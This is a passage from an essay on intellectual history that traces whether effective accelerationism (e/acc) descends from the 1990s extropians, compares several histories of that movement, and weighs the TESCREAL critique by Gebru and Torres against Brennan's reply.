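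The name also fits what the company makes. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, Verdon explains that a quantum computer works only if engineers keep removing random noise from it, which he had found took too many resources. Extropic's "thermodynamic computer" would use that noise to do the calculations that AI needs. A physicist naming a machine that gets order out of disorder could easily turn "entropic" into "extropic", just as More and Tom Bell's magazine took its title from the opposite of entropy. The change of name therefore doesn't show whether Verdon borrowed the word from them or arrived at it the same way.

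His reading is better documented. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he and bayeslord credit the physicist Jeremy England, the philosopher Nick Land and Srinivasan. They do not mention More, the Extropy Institute or the list. They admire Srinivasan's "network states", online communities that acquire land and govern themselves, and imagine an "archipelago" of them competing for members and capital. The idea resembles the private law that Bell described in 1991, but they got it from Srinivasan. In the 2026 Manifold interview, Verdon also credited the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory holds that the brain predicts its surroundings and acts to make those predictions come true.

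The founders write in the notes that e/acc has no particular loyalty to biological bodies, "in contrast to transhumanism", and describe transhumanists as anchored to the human form. This suggests that they did not have the extropians in mind, since self-transformation was one of More's principles and many subscribers to the old list were eager to leave their bodies behind.

The long list of "patron saints" in Marc Andreessen's manifesto similarly includes Land, Ray Kurzweil and David Friedman, an economist whose work on private law many extropians knew, but not More or Bell. So Andreessen had read some of the writers the extropians read. In the 2022 tweet that introduced e/acc, quoted in The New Atlantis, Beff Jezos called the movement a direct product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere".

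Extropian ideas did reach e/acc by one route, through the people e/acc opposes. Verdon told Manifold that when he moved to the San Francisco area, every AI laboratory was a "doomer lab" and he wanted to create a counterweight. He accuses Anthropic of being obsessed with building a "singleton AI". "Singleton" is Bostrom's word, and Bostrom was discussing the idea with More on the extropian list in 1997. Bayeslord was also reacting to a paper by Bostrom. The founders of e/acc therefore took part of their vocabulary and much of their motive from former extropians whose conclusions they rejected.

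Prisco's reaction is evidence that e/acc resembles extropianism. In December 2023, he wrote on Turing Church that extropy had set his mind on fire in the 1990s and that e/acc "gives me similar vibes". But he had no part in starting e/acc, and he came to its texts as an outsider more than a year after its founders wrote them.

### Histories of the extropians

The extropians were important as the first group to argue with one another for years about self-improving machines and superhuman intelligence, but the ideas were older. I. J. Good described the self-improving machine in 1965, and Vinge was writing about superhuman intelligence before *Extropy* printed its first issue. Several later histories nonetheless trace nearly everything to the extropians. In The Last Invention's podcast *The AI Doomers*, a speaker says that the whole story of AGI and AI risk "descends from" one odd group of futurists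 in the 1980s, which is too strong.

The novelist and software engineer Jon Evans gave a fuller account in his late 2022 series "Extropia's Children". He follows members of the list into AI safety, cryptocurrency, the rationalist community around LessWrong and effective altruism, and writes at length about the groups that went badly wrong. His method suits a question about descent because he follows particular people from one project to the next. But he was writing only months after e/acc began, so he cannot settle how it relates to these movements.

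*The Future Is Extropian* makes the broadest case, under the phrase "lineage not coincidence". It argues that five quite different developments (Bitcoin, AGI, rationalism, network states and prediction markets) express the same assumptions about freedom, information and cooperation, and that people did not invent them independently. The writer, a former list administrator, has first-hand knowledge as a director of the Extropy Institute from 2001 to 2004 who met Hal Finney through Idea Futures. But the writer also presents their own philosophy as the next stage of the extropian tradition, and so has a reason to make that tradition's influence look large.

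| Claimed descendant | Connection with the early lists | What came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | Adam Back announced hashcash, the basis of its mining, to the Cypherpunks list in 1997 | Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta's linked timestamps, from an industrial laboratory |
| AGI | Legg suggested the term to Ben Goertzel in about 2002 | The physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997 |
| Rationalism | Hanson and Yudkowsky blogged together before Yudkowsky started LessWrong | Psychologists' research on errors of judgement |
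| Network states | Bell wrote Ulex, a set of open-source legal rules for new communities | Srinivasan's book and Paul Romer's charter cities |
| Prediction markets | Hanson promoted idea futures among extropians | The University of Iowa opened an election market in 1988 |

Rationalism has the strongest claim to descent from the early lists, because the same two people carried their argument from the list to the blog. Bitcoin's descent is less clear. Nakamoto's paper cites Dai's b-money, but Nakamoto told Dai in 2008 that he had learned of it from Back, who noticed the resemblance when the paper was nearly ready. Dai has said that, as he understands it, Nakamoto worked out the idea without reading his article, so the citation may only record a resemblance noticed late. *a double feature on the extropians* calls Finney, Dai and Szabo the likely candidates for Nakamoto. If one of them was Nakamoto,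 the descent would be certain, but nobody has proved it, and the exchange with Dai counts against Dai being Nakamoto.

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, wrote a more hostile history in "The Politics of Superintelligence" (*Noema*, December 2025). He argues that predictions of an all-powerful machine, whether optimistic or dire, give a few companies authority over the future and distract people from what AI is already doing to them. This may help explain why executives like to talk about superintelligence, but it cannot explain how the extropians came to believe in it, because in 1996 they had no companies to promote and few people paid attention to them.

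### One ideology or a quarrel

The most influential critics of this tradition treat it as one ideology. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be part of the tradition, call it TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that our effect on the distant future matters enormously. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, presents their 2024 paper as an answer to why anyone set out to build AGI.

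Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. In their view, the racism, sexism and prejudice against disabled people that accompanied it are still widespread among people who build AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while talk of safety and benefiting humanity lets companies escape responsibility. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that Gebru and Torres see AGI's lack of a defined purpose as the problem. An engineer can test a bridge against a known load, but a machine meant to do everything has no such limit to test against.

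Some of the history supports them. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. In 1996 Bostrom told the extropian list that he believed black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologized in January 2023. These facts show that racist ideas were present in the movement and that a leading member once expressed them. Showing that these ideas motivate the building of AGI would require evidence about the people who have worked on it, many of whom wanted money or scientific success and had never heard of the extropians. The argument about undefined tasks does not depend on this history.

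The concept of existential risk is another real connection that is easy to exaggerate. A philosopher who had moved from criticizing transhumanism to accepting it told Mindplex that the term first meant "anything that might prevent us from creating a posthuman civilization". Bostrom's 2002 paper on the subject appeared in a transhumanist journal, but he defined existential risk there as anything that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential, which people with no wish to become posthuman can also want to prevent.

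The best-known reply, Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share several unusual assumptions: that human minds are not special, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do a great deal to shape it, and that intelligent life should spread to the stars. But Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while Andreessen thinks that delay kills people. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much the same to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. A label for such shared assumptions is useful to an outsider but is a poor guide to which policies either side will support.

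Torres argued in a December 2023 essay on e/acc that accelerationists and people who fear AI want the same utopia among the stars, and differ mainly over how likely AI is to destroy humanity on the way there. That is a fair description of More and Yudkowsky in January 2026. But how likely a technology is to kill everyone is an important question, and people who agree on it can act together without sharing a utopia. Brennan notes that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres is therefore closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen on whether governments should halt AI research.

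Brennan adds that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and that Torres tends to treat anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. No letter in the acronym stands for libertarianism or the cypherpunks, and Brennan's definition of extropianism mentions space travel and posthuman minds but not spontaneous order. More, May, Verdon and Buterin most clearly share a distrust of central control, and each of them differs on this point from the Yudkowsky who designed the Sysop.
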